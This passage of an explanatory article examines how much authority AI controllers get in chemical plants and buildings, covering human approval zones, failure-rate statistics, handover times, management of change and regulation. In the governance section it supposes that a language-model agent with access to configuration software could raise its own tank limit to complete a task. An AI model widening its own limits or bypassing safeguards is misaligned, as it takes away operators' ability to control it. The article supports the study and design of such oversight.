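Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. Cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve the rest. The total is only a rough measure of the backlog because it includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers and leaves out waits shorter than two minutes. Waymo gave no figures for the number of requests or remote workers, so nobody can check the case against the queueing calculation.

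Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In a filing under San Francisco's name, the city's agencies reported long waits for 911 dispatchers and three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. A plant that routes AI requests and emergency calls through the same control-room operator has the same weakness.

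Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car did roughly what its designers intended when it stopped and asked for human input, but the procedure failed because hundreds of cars faced the same situation at once.

To catch such surges sooner, Waymo now has an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross with fewer requests. In a plant, an operator could similarly make one decision that all ten tanks should use PID control because the feed is foaming, but a mistake would then affect every tank.

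### When a human check makes results worse

The power cut also supports the case for asking people less often. Waymo said it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and they no longer suited the size of its fleet. When automation is reliable, people and machines together tend to do better as the machine takes on more of the task, and a person who steps in can add delay or make a mistake. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

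An invented example shows when approval is worth having. Suppose an operator refuses half of the AI's bad proposals but also, by mistake, 2% of its good ones. For every 1,000 proposals, the average results would be:

| Share of proposals that are good | Bad ones refused | Bad ones accepted | Good ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 18 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |

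When 99% of the AI's proposed actions are good, the operator blocks four good actions for every bad one. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a bad action does more than four times as much harm as refusing a good one, even before counting the operator's time. At 99.9%, it has to do 40 times as much. A small valve movement on a healthy tank doesn't meet that test. Diverting the inflow into another product's tank probably does, because wrongly approving it can spoil both products, while wrongly refusing it causes a short delay.

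The operator is also unlikely to keep catching half of the bad proposals. Bainbridge argued that people stop monitoring effectively once automation has worked acceptably for a long time. If one proposal in a thousand were bad and the operator caught only a tenth of those, a bad action would have to do 200 times as much harm as refusing a good one for approval to be worthwhile.

But this argument depends on knowing how reliable the AI is in the conditions where it asks for approval. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time on the usual feed may be right only half the time on foaming feed. The argument is therefore a good reason to drop approvals for routine actions only when those actions fall inside the trained region.

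### Practice, staffing and earlier warning

Bainbridge's first remedy for lost skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. An operator who works 180 shifts a year and runs one of the 20 units by hand each shift would practice on every unit nine times a year. This practice maintains the operator's feel for the valves, but only in normal running, and the plant has to accept somewhat worse control during each session.

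Operators need a simulator to practise handling faults. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only an accurate one could teach fast reactions. To prepare operators for unforeseen faults, training should cover general strategies for working out what is wrong as well as set responses, because operators are relied on to handle the cases that their instructions don't cover.

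Practice can't shorten a queue. The next table compares ways to do that when half of an operator's units go into yellow together.

| Arrangement | Ordinary workload | Wait for the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units, six minutes for each request | 60% | 54 minutes |
| 20 units, three minutes for each request | 30% | 27 minutes |
| 10 units, six minutes for each request | 30% | 24 minutes |
| 4 units, six minutes for each request | 12% | 6 minutes |
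| 20 units, one decision for all ten affected | 60% | None |

Halving the number of units per operator doubles the staff and still leaves the last unit waiting 24 minutes. With four units each, operators would have little to do for most of the shift, which brings back the problem of keeping their attention. The single decision costs least, but it works only for disturbances that engineers have foreseen and that require the same response everywhere. It also doesn't reduce the ordinary workload, though the plant can do that by not asking operators to approve routine actions.

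Earlier warning gives the operator time to understand what the process is doing before acting. The forecasts at the Port Arthur refinery came an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, almost as long as the shortest time Bainbridge's operators took to prepare for a shift. But each forecast is also another message to read. If each of the 20 units produced one forecast in a 12-hour shift, the forecasts would take up more than a quarter of the six alarms an hour the target allows.

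In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies, arguing that training, procedures, better design and more automation can each add to the problem it is meant to solve. A plant should therefore time how quickly its operators respond to a disturbance that puts several units into yellow at once, both before and after it introduces a remedy.

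Some processes are too fast for any of this to help. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would automate it and leave it to people only if the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

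## Results from working plants and the case for widening the green zone

For six months, operators at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, reviewed the valve settings an AI controller proposed and manually entered the ones they accepted. Then they let the AI move the valves itself, and it has done so for more than four years. Few plants have published such a long record, so this one is a good test of how much experience justifies a wider green zone.

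### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distilling it from a mixture of hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. One column is heated by both steam and waste heat from other processes. Operators wanted to use as much of the waste heat as possible, but its supply varies, and rain or snow can upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. Neither PID loops nor advanced process control could balance a steady liquid level against the use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

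ENEOS chose the column for that reason. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, said the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well. The choice also made success easier to show, because the AI only had to do better than manual adjustment.

The project started in August 2020, and the AI gained authority in stages. It first learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its choices with past and live operating data. Yokogawa (2022) lists the questions they asked, including what the AI did when problems occurred, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. If the AI's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team went back to training it.

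For the next six months, operators had to approve the AI's proposed settings. If the AI proposed new settings as often as operators had been making adjustments, they reviewed about 17,500 proposals, or four an hour. That rate would use up two-thirds of the alarm target of six an hour, which is too much for a permanent arrangement. But these operators were already working out and entering the settings themselves, so reviewing a proposal probably added little work.

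In the last stage, the AI controlled the valves directly within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, operators could stop the AI, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that the test had to last at least 30 days to count as a success. It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and ended when the unit shut down for scheduled maintenance. The AI replaced roughly 3,360 rounds of manual adjustment, no one took over from it, and all product stayed within specification.

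However, a member of the plant's staff recalls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI turned out to be right, or at least harmless, but the calls suggest that operators did not feel free to switch it off on their own judgement. If the level had been rising quickly, phoning first would have used up part of the time they had to take over.

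After the maintenance, the AI went back into service. Over the following year it handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and daily changes in the feed, and it cut steam use by about 40%. Yokogawa (2023) specifies in a footnote that the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving is not 40% of the plant's total steam use. The baseline was also earlier manual control, so differences in weather, feed or production rate could account for some of the saving. Luo and colleagues reduced that problem in their cooling trials by switching controllers every day.

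The green zone at Yokkaichi is narrow. The AI moves two valves and works within 5% of the target level, and the staff hope to narrow that band to 2%. Yokogawa and ENEOS describe fixed limits and an off-switch but no monitor that checks whether conditions still resemble those the AI was trained on, so an operator apparently has to notice when the feed is unfamiliar.

The fallback also depends on a person. Staff say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation, but on this column that meant adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. An operator hired since 2022 may never have done that for a full shift. Bainbridge warned that this skill fades while the automation works well, so operators may be getting less able to take over the longer the AI runs successfully.

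### AI control as a standard function

Plants that install the November 2026 release of Yokogawa's CENTUM can use AI control without a separate integration project, which makes it available well beyond Yokkaichi. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems, according to Le Fil IA, a news site whose articles AI agents write and publish without human review.

The Yokkaichi record does not carry over to other buyers of the function, because each plant needs a model trained for its own process, and the four years of evidence come from one model, or a few versions of it, on one column. A buyer can copy the method, including the months of approval. But once the function is a standard part of the software, a plant under pressure to save steam may be tempted to shorten the approval stage.

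The release also includes an estimator that calculates a product's concentration or quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. This could help a controller that would otherwise wait for a laboratory result. If the AI controller used the estimate as an input, one learned model would depend on another. An unfamiliar feed could make the estimate wrong, and the controller would then respond correctly to a false value. The zone monitor would therefore have to check that both models were operating within their trained regions.

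A second site is much larger. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that it and the oil company Aramco had commissioned multiple autonomous control agents. Le Fil IA reports that they run a unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Preliminary measurements show that the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. These figures don't measure how often the agents failed or handed over control.

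### Borouge, Nvidia's headquarters and Evonik Oxeno

In Honeywell's pilot at the Borouge complex in Abu Dhabi, AI agents dealt with faults, whereas the Yokkaichi controller handles everyday running. Honeywell executive Rahul Negi says in ManufacturingTomorrow's *Why 2026 Will Redefine Manufacturing Autonomy* that the system could operate a furnace and a gas redistillation unit without human intervention in specific failure scenarios, within defined safety parameters. The green zone therefore covered only specified faults, and operators presumably handled any others, though Negi does not describe how the system recognised those.

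Evidence on faults builds up slowly because faults are rare. A plant can speed this up by staging faults, but the results then apply only to those faults. Negi does not report how many scenarios the pilot included, how often the team repeated each one or whether any attempt failed. In June 2026, Honeywell called the pilot a live proof of concept and planned to start selling the product in the third quarter. Borouge still intended to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it. Honeywell expects the product to let each operator take on more responsibilities, which could mean longer waits when several units need help at once.

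Honeywell is more cautious with buildings. Its Forge Cognition platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but the company has not enabled the autonomous one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). Suresh Venkatarayalu, the chief technology officer, expects people to stay in the loop for two or three more years and customers to decide after that when to switch. Buildings are usually less hazardous than petrochemical plants, so danger alone does not explain how much authority Honeywell gives its agents.

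Honeywell tested the platform at Nvidia's headquarters in California, where it covered about 900 pieces of equipment. Honeywell reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system. It also identified possible energy savings of nearly 10%, which the building has not yet achieved. Operators decide whether to act on the agents' advice, so every change to the equipment is in the yellow zone.

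However, an AI that sorts alarms also has authority over what the operator sees. Suppose 1,000 alarms include 50 real ones. If the AI removes 90% of the 950 false alarms, the operator is left with 145 alarms, and about a third of them are real instead of one in 20. But if it also hides two real alarms, the operator can't respond to them. Operators at Nvidia can open each alarm the agents have classified and mark whether they agree, which would reveal such mistakes if someone regularly checked the dismissed alarms. Lichtenberg gives no figure for real alarms that the agents dismissed.

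Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, uses software called COMPAS to recommend how to run the separation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material. The operator makes the final decision, so the system has no green zone. Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and over 8.8% less carbon dioxide in the first applications, and it sees potential for savings of 9% to 18% in the long term. The plants had been running with generous margins to protect product quality, and the software finds operating points that use less energy and still meet the specification.

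COMPAS shows that a plant can save energy while a person approves every change. This arrangement suits a process whose best operating point changes slowly enough for someone to consider each recommendation. Comparing the 6% saving with the 40% at Yokkaichi does not show what autonomy adds, because the two figures have different baselines. Evonik does not report how often operators reject the advice, which would show whether they are catching mistakes and how much of the possible saving they forgo.

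Evonik trained the AI on more than one million simulated operating scenarios because plant records contain only a fraction of the possible states. Testing every combination of just a high and a low value for 20 variables takes 1,048,576 scenarios, so the trained region may still have gaps between the simulated points, particularly where the process changes sharply.

| Site | What the AI does alone | What a person decides | What the companies report |
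|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS, Yokkaichi | Moves two valves within fixed limits | Every setting for the first six months; now, whether to stop the AI | 840 hours without a takeover; about 40% less steam to hold the level |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Handles specified faults on a furnace and a gas redistillation unit | Presumably all other faults | A successful proof of concept, without trial counts |
| Nvidia's headquarters | Sorts alarms | Every change to equipment | Up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts; a possible energy saving of nearly 10% |
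| Evonik Oxeno | Nothing | Every change to the process | About 6% less steam for each unit of product |

### How much a clean record proves

A controller that has never failed may still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails with probability p in each hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is usually taken as the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

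(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 35-day run at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours. By the statistical rule of three, a run of that length without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above one in 280 hours. A controller that failed on average once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, would still have had a 43% chance of completing the run without a failure.

| Time without a failure | Failure rates it rules out |
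|---|---|
| 840 hours (the 35-day run) | Above 1 in 280 hours |
| 1 year | Above 1 in 2,900 hours |
| 4 years | Above 1 in 11,700 hours |
| 34 years | Above 1 in 100,000 hours |

The four-year figure favors the AI because it is based on continuous running with a single model, but the column stopped for maintenance and the model changed at least once. Sakura's statement that the AI has had no model-related problems also depends on what ENEOS counts as a problem and whether any problems went unnoticed.

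The last row is based on IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems. When engineers work out how much protection a plant needs, they may not assume that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours unless they treat it as a safety system. The standard does not require every controller to prove that rate. Even so, four years of clean running on one column is only about an eighth of what it would take to support that rate from operating experience alone.

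The rate in the standard covers dangerous failures of the whole control system, including its sensors and valves, while Sakura's covers only failures of the AI model. Most model failures would also be harmless. For example, a batch might need reprocessing. The AI could therefore fail more often than once in 100,000 hours without making the column more dangerous.

A short operating record is more acceptable when the plant has independent protection. Suppose an interlock fails to act one time in 100 when it is needed. If the AI drove the process to the interlock once every 280 hours, both would fail about once every three years. If it did so once every 11,700 hours, both would fail about once in 130 years. This calculation holds only if the interlock does not share a sensor or valve with the AI. The calculation also explains why Sakura's rule that the AI was "never the only safety barrier"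 did more to make the first 35 days safe than anything the companies knew about the AI's reliability.

A failure rate that is tolerable on one column can be a problem across a whole industry. The record from Yokkaichi doesn't rule out a rate of one failure every 11,700 hours. At that rate, 1,000 plants each running an AI controller would have about 750 failures a year, or two a day.

Pooling operating hours from similar plants gives an answer sooner. Ten columns running for three and a half years would supply about 300,000 hours. Evonik is preparing for something like this with Siemens. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that Henrik Hahn, Evonik's chief digital transformation officer, wants to validate new functions at a type of plant that Evonik operates in several comparable versions. The functions will start by observing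 or advising and later act directly within defined safety boundaries. But ten columns that run the same model on the same supplier's feed are not ten independent tests, because if that feed never foams, none of them shows how the AI handles foam.

Some customers expect far higher accuracy than any of these records can show. Venkatarayalu said that Honeywell's customers demand 99.9999% accuracy, while leading AI models "could be at 85%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*). The 85% figure is a conference remark, not a test result. The customers' figure allows one error in a million decisions, and by the rule of three, demonstrating it takes three million decisions without an error. That would take nearly six years at one decision a minute, or more than 85 years at one every 15 minutes.

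### Promotion after hundreds of operations

*Safe-SDL* proposes a rule for giving an AI-run laboratory more autonomy. At first, a person monitors the AI continuously. After enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds", the AI may work alone within a defined domain while a person stands by. A safety incident or a broken constraint automatically returns the AI to continuous monitoring. It can advance again only after staff have found the cause and checked the correction.

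The paper says that this history should statistically validate claims about safety, but a few hundred operations validate only a modest claim. By the rule of three, 300 clean operations rule out failure rates above 1%. A laboratory that runs 20 operations a day at a 1% failure rate would have an incident every five days. That may be acceptable if an incident means a wasted sample, but not if it means a fire. The number should therefore depend on the harm that a failure could do:

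| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean operations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The rule works even less well for a continuous process, where it is unclear what counts as one operation. If each round of valve adjustments at Yokkaichi counted as one, the AI would have reached 300 in 75 hours, and the six months of approval would have supplied about 17,500 rounds, enough to rule out rates above one in 5,800. But adjustments 15 minutes apart are made in nearly the same weather and on nearly the same feed, so 300 of them over three calm days are closer to one test than to 300.

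Counting disturbances would be more informative for deciding how well the AI copes with trouble, and it can make a clean record look much less impressive. A plant could record each cold front, feed change or sudden loss of waste heat and note whether the AI handled it. Suppose a column has ten sharp disturbances a year. If the AI handles all of them for four years, it has passed 40 tests, which rules out only failure rates above 7.5%, or about one disturbance in 13.

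Near misses provide evidence sooner than failures do. *Safe-SDL* recommends studying them because they have the same causes as incidents but do no harm. Suppose that in one year of AI control, the tank's level exceeds 5.5 metres 50 times, 5.75 metres ten times and 6 metres twice. The count falls by a factor of five with each extra quarter of a metre, so engineers might expect the level to pass 6.25 metres about once every two and a half years. This estimate covers only ordinary swings, not faults such as a stuck valve.

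*Safe-SDL* does not test its threshold, and its first version defers deployment results to later versions. Its proposal to rely on demonstrated competence rather than a fixed timetable is still sensible. A plant could combine the two approaches by requiring both a minimum period, so that the AI operates in different seasons, and a minimum number of disturbances of each important kind. At Yokkaichi, a full year covered the 40-degree range of temperatures, whereas January alone would not have, however many adjustments the AI made.

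### Evidence from outside the present zone

The AI builds its record inside the existing green zone, so even a long and varied record lacks evidence about the conditions a wider zone would add, which is where the plant needs it most. If the tank's AI has always worked between four and six metres, ten years without problems give little reason to trust it at 6.5 metres.

The plant can collect that evidence in the yellow zone, as ENEOS did before it had a green zone. Whenever the level is between 6 and 6.5 metres, the AI proposes a move and the operator accepts or refuses it. But a well-run tank is seldom in that range. If it spends 2% of its time there, a year yields 175 hours of evidence, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above one in 58 hours. Engineers could collect evidence faster by raising the level on purpose, with an operator ready to take over and the next unit prepared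 for a change in flow. They could also test rarer cases in a simulator, if they have first checked its predictions against the real tank at that level.

Results from proposals that operators approved are weaker evidence for widening the green zone than results from direct control. If operators refuse the worst proposals, staff know that those looked wrong but not what effect they would have had. If operators accept every proposal and nothing goes wrong, the record shows that the AI's moves were harmless in those conditions, but it doesn't show that anyone was checking them. The plant should therefore record the refusals and the reasons for them, along with the results of the moves that went ahead.

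An AI's record, however good, cannot justify moving a boundary that exists to give a person time. The tank's limit is 65% so that a person can take over before the interlock acts, even if a valve sticks or a pump fails. An AI that never made a mistake would not prevent either fault. To move the limit, the plant has to change the equipment, speed up the response or rely on an automatic fallback.

A good record can justify widening the other parts of the green zone. For example, a plant might treat a new feed as part of the trained region after weeks of approved operation, or raise the AI's largest permitted move from five to eight percentage points a minute. Plants should make these changes one at a time. If a plant allows a new feed and larger moves in the same week and the level starts to swing, nobody will know which change to reverse.

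### When an old record stops counting

Anyone who approves a wider green zone is relying on the next year being like the years on record. Retraining is the most obvious reason it might not be. A new version of the model may behave better on average but worse in some condition that the old version handled, and the recorded operating hours come from the old version.

Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use at Yokkaichi after the plant was modified during the 2022 shutdown, and presented this as evidence of robustness. It later reported that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. In that case, the first version ran for the 840 hours and the second for the following year, and there is little evidence that either could run for long after the plant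 had changed.

A plant that retrains its AI can still use part of the old version's record. Engineers can feed four years of logged readings to the new version and compare its choices with the old one's. At one every 15 minutes, that is about 140,000 decisions. If the two versions agree on 99% of them, the old record is reasonable evidence for that 99%, and the engineers can concentrate on the 1,400 or so where they differ. In those conditions, the new version can propose moves for approval before it acts alone. Staff at Yokkaichi can also go back to their current model if the one they are developing doesn't work.

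When a controller keeps learning in service, no single version builds up a long record. Yokogawa tried such a controller at its semiconductor factory in Komagane, where an AI runs the air conditioning for the clean rooms. Kanokogi, who helped invent the algorithm, describes how the AI experimented on the real equipment during a one-day outage and developed a working model after about 20 attempts. It kept refining the model through 2020, and the factory used 3.6% less gas. If such a controller changed every week, each version would run for at most 168 hours, which even without a failure would only rule out failure rates above one in 56 hours. The risk was modest at Komagane because clean rooms change temperature slowly and the company chose an application with little potential for harm. Freezing the model between reviews is safer for a process that can overflow or explode.

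New feedstock changes the process even if the model stays the same. The AI at Yokkaichi now has experience with the plant's daily variations, but not with a supplier's mixture that falls outside that range. The green zone needs to shrink only when the plant runs on the new feed, because the AI's record on the old feed still applies whenever the plant uses it.

Changing equipment can affect more of the record. If engineers replace the tank's inlet valve with one that lets through twice the flow at the same opening, a five-point move has twice the effect, so the AI's usual moves are twice as large as they should be. The fastest possible rise may also have doubled. The engineers would have to retest the AI and recalculate the boundary. A like-for-like replacement needs much less work, perhaps a day of comparing the new valve's response with the old one's.

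Some changes, such as pipes fouling and catalysts aging, don't appear in a maintenance log but slowly make the plant differ from its simulator. *Safe-SDL* recommends comparing the simulator's predictions with what happens and, if the two keep diverging, restricting operations until someone has found the reason.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Approval wherever its choices differ from the old version's |
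| New feed | Yellow for that feed only |
| Valve, pump or pipe of a different size | Yellow until engineers have recalculated the boundary and retested the AI |
| Predictions and measurements keep diverging | Smaller permitted moves, or the fallback, until staff find the cause |
| Fewer operators on shift, or no recent practice | An earlier boundary, because takeover will be slower |
| The AI causes an incident | Fallback at once; green returns after staff have found and fixed the cause |

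After an incident, the cause matters more than the effect on the statistics. One failure in four years raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from one in 11,700 hours to one in 7,400. But if the AI failed because it mistook foam for liquid, it will probably do so again the next time the feed foams. The plant should take foaming feed out of the green zone, though the AI's record on ordinary feed remains nearly as good as before. If nobody can find the cause, the engineers don't know which conditions to exclude, so the AI should go back to needing a person's approval in all conditions.

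## Who sets the boundaries and who is responsible for them

Someone has to approve a wider green zone, however good the AI's record is, and nobody at the plant knows enough to judge the change alone. The process engineer knows how fast a tank can fill, the operators know how long they need to take over, and the supplier knows what data the AI was trained on.

### One boundary from request to approval

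Suppose the tank's green zone ends at 60%, and the production manager asks for 70% so that the AI can let the level swing further and keep the flow to the next unit steadier. (The people are as invented as the tank.)

The process engineer puts the fastest credible rise at 1% a minute. The safety engineer starts from the interlock at 80% and, with the ten-minute takeover assumed so far, gets a limit of 65%. Then the operators time themselves on a busy night shift and need 14 minutes:

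80 − 1 × (1 + 14 + 2) − 2 = 61

A person can therefore be the safeguard only up to 61%. An automatic fallback would allow 75%, but the supplier reports that the AI's training data stops at 65%. Site management can set the limit at 61% now, 65% once engineers have tested the fallback, or 70% once the supplier has also retrained and tested the AI. Management decides which of this work to pay for, but it can't raise the limit to 70% just by accepting more risk.

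| Who | What they know best | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | How fast the level can rise, and how the valves and pumps fail | The operating range and the AI's largest permitted moves |
| Safety engineer | The trip settings, and what happens if a safeguard fails | The highest limit anyone may approve |
| Operators | How long a takeover takes on a bad night, and which gauges they distrust | Whether they can do what the boundary asks of them |
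| AI supplier | The training range and the model's known failures | Where the model is fit for use |
| Site management | The budget, the staffing and the company's tolerance for risk | Whether to go ahead within the others' limits |

Sharma (2026) divides the work in a similar way in *Safe AI action in industrial operations*, an article from the software company HiveMQ. Operations and engineering set the process limits, security staff control access, and safety and quality staff add requirements where the use demands them. The people who run the data systems then confirm that software can enforce each condition. For example, software cannot enforce a rule that the AI may act only on the usual feed unless the zone monitor receives a signal identifying the feed in the pipe.

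CISA's list of key people for governing AI in plants covers senior leaders, technical experts, cybersecurity teams and, where needed, AI vendors. It has no separate entry for process-safety engineers or control-room operators, although their figures ruled out 70% on the tank before anyone considered the AI.

The approval should record the limit and the figures it is based on, the model version and the operating region it was trained on, the actions delegated to the AI, the date of the last timed takeover, and an expiry date. Manufacturing Today also calls for a named business owner who stays responsible for the decisions, even when the AI makes most of them. CISA advises plants to log the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of machines and users. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell whether the AI or the operator moved a valve.

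### When a limit moves or the model changes

Plants already have a procedure that can cover changes to zone boundaries. It is called management of change, and it requires the right people to review the effects before anyone alters equipment, limits or operating instructions. In the United States, a federal process-safety rule (29 CFR 1910.119) requires this procedure at plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals. Before a change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it.

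Moving the tank's limit from 60% to 61% clearly needs such a review. Retraining is easier to miss, because no number on the operator's screen changes. The plant should treat every retraining as a change, because a retrained model can have the same average accuracy and still make worse choices in some conditions. A supplier could argue that a model with the same inputs, outputs and average accuracy is exempt under the US rule as a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification, such as a new pump of the same type. Comparing the models on logged readings can keep the review short.

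Koelemij (2026, *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*) argues that management of change should cover data sources as well as models, and warns that a decision can be correct in principle but unsafe because its data is stale. For example, engineers might move a tank's level gauge to a new network, which delays its readings by 30 seconds. The model hasn't changed, but if the level is rising by four percentage points a minute, the AI acts on a reading that is two points too low. A change in what the AI optimises needs the same review, since a bigger reward for saving steam may push it closer to its limits.

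The supplier may also be able to change the model remotely. CISA advises owners to keep control over when AI features are on or off, and to require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should also bar any update that the plant has not accepted, because an update could move the edge of the trained region without anyone on site knowing.

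Temporary changes need an end date. If a manager lets the AI run up to 65% "until Monday" because an upstream tank is full, the control system should automatically restore the old limit on Monday. Anyone who wants to keep the higher limit then has to ask for it.

### Who may widen a zone and who may only narrow it

Everyone in the table should have to agree before the green zone is widened, but any one of them should be able to narrow it. An operator who distrusts the level gauge can move the tank to yellow at once and explain later. The safety engineer can lower the limit after a failed valve test, and the supplier can withdraw approval for a feed that caused trouble at another site. The zone monitor also narrows the zone when data quality or conditions change, as Manufacturing Today recommends. The monitor can restore the approved zone when conditions recover, but it can't widen that zone.

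The AI should have no role in setting its own limits. This matters most for language-model agents, which may have access to the software where engineers store those limits. An agent that could edit the tank's configuration could raise the limit to 70% to complete a task. Koelemij would also bar AI from changing trip settings or shutdown logic, suppressing safety functions or bypassing safeguards.

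Narrowing zones can also overload operators. If a cautious engineer narrows every zone and the number of requests doubles, the operator with 20 units has 72 minutes of work an hour instead of 36. A narrowing that affects many units should therefore put them under fallback control instead of sending more proposals to one person. The plant should also review each narrowing within a few days, without penalising whoever made it, because operators who expect trouble for a false alarm will stop raising alarms.

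### What the official texts require

The guidance that CISA published with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and other agencies in December 2025 is voluntary. It advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's output, but gives no values. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which discourages a large green zone without forbidding one.

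IEC 61511 is older and much firmer about the red zone. The safety instrumented system must be separate enough from ordinary control that a control failure can't compromise it, and any change to it needs prior authorisation. Under the standard, engineers can credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The zone monitor and the fallback usually run in that system alongside the AI. If the AI's failures would drive the tank to its interlock once a year, the monitor and fallback together can reduce the rate used in the safety calculation to once in ten years at best.

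*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) summarises two ISO/IEC documents from 2024 that deal directly with AI. TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related functions, including the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. TS 8200 covers controllability, including whether people can observe the system, whether control can pass to them and how to verify that it does. A plant that followed TS 8200 would test its handovers, but its own engineers would still have to decide when a handover should happen.

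Japan's guideline on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety, which three government bodies first issued in 2020, is closer to a working procedure. It separates three kinds of requirement: what the plant needs from the whole system in use, how good the AI's output must be to meet that need, and the quality of the data and model inside. The plant owner and the supplier set the targets for their own application. For the tank, the owner would bring the 80% interlock and the 14-minute takeover to the discussion, and the supplier would bring the 65% training limit.

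#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

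From then on, Article 14 will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The company that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, so a green zone is lawful. But Article 14 does not specify how much time an operator must have to respond, so a system could have the required stop button whether it gives the operator two minutes to act or twenty.

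Many plants will fall outside these rules. The infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants. Even at a waterworks, AI is high-risk under this category only if it is a safety component. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

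It is hard to say whether a valve controller is a safety component. Under the amended Article 6, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely to optimise performance and has no bearing on safety. Suppose the tank holds a treatment chemical at a waterworks and the AI runs the inlet valve to save energy. If the interlock works, an AI failure only stops the feed pump, but without the interlock the tank overflows. Article 6 doesn't specify whether to take the interlock into account when judging the danger of a failure.

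A learned zone monitor fits the definition better than the controller it checks, because the monitor is meant to prevent harm. The European Commission's example, an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, is also a protective system. A waterworks' monitor could therefore be high-risk even if its valve controller is not.

Adding human approval would not take either one out of the high-risk class. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. A disclaimer that forbids high-risk uses also isn't enough to avoid the classification if the supplier's marketing encourages those uses.

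The rules for older systems could discourage retraining. Systems in service before the new dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. A waterworks that installs its AI in November 2027 would have a reason not to retrain the model, even if the process has changed and the model needs it.

Widening a zone can also shift legal duties from the supplier to the plant. Under Article 25, a company that gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider. For example, a gas network might buy an AI to save energy and later rely on it to keep the pressure below a dangerous level. The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly specified that the system should not be turned into a high-risk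 one, which gives suppliers a reason to put that restriction in every contract.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

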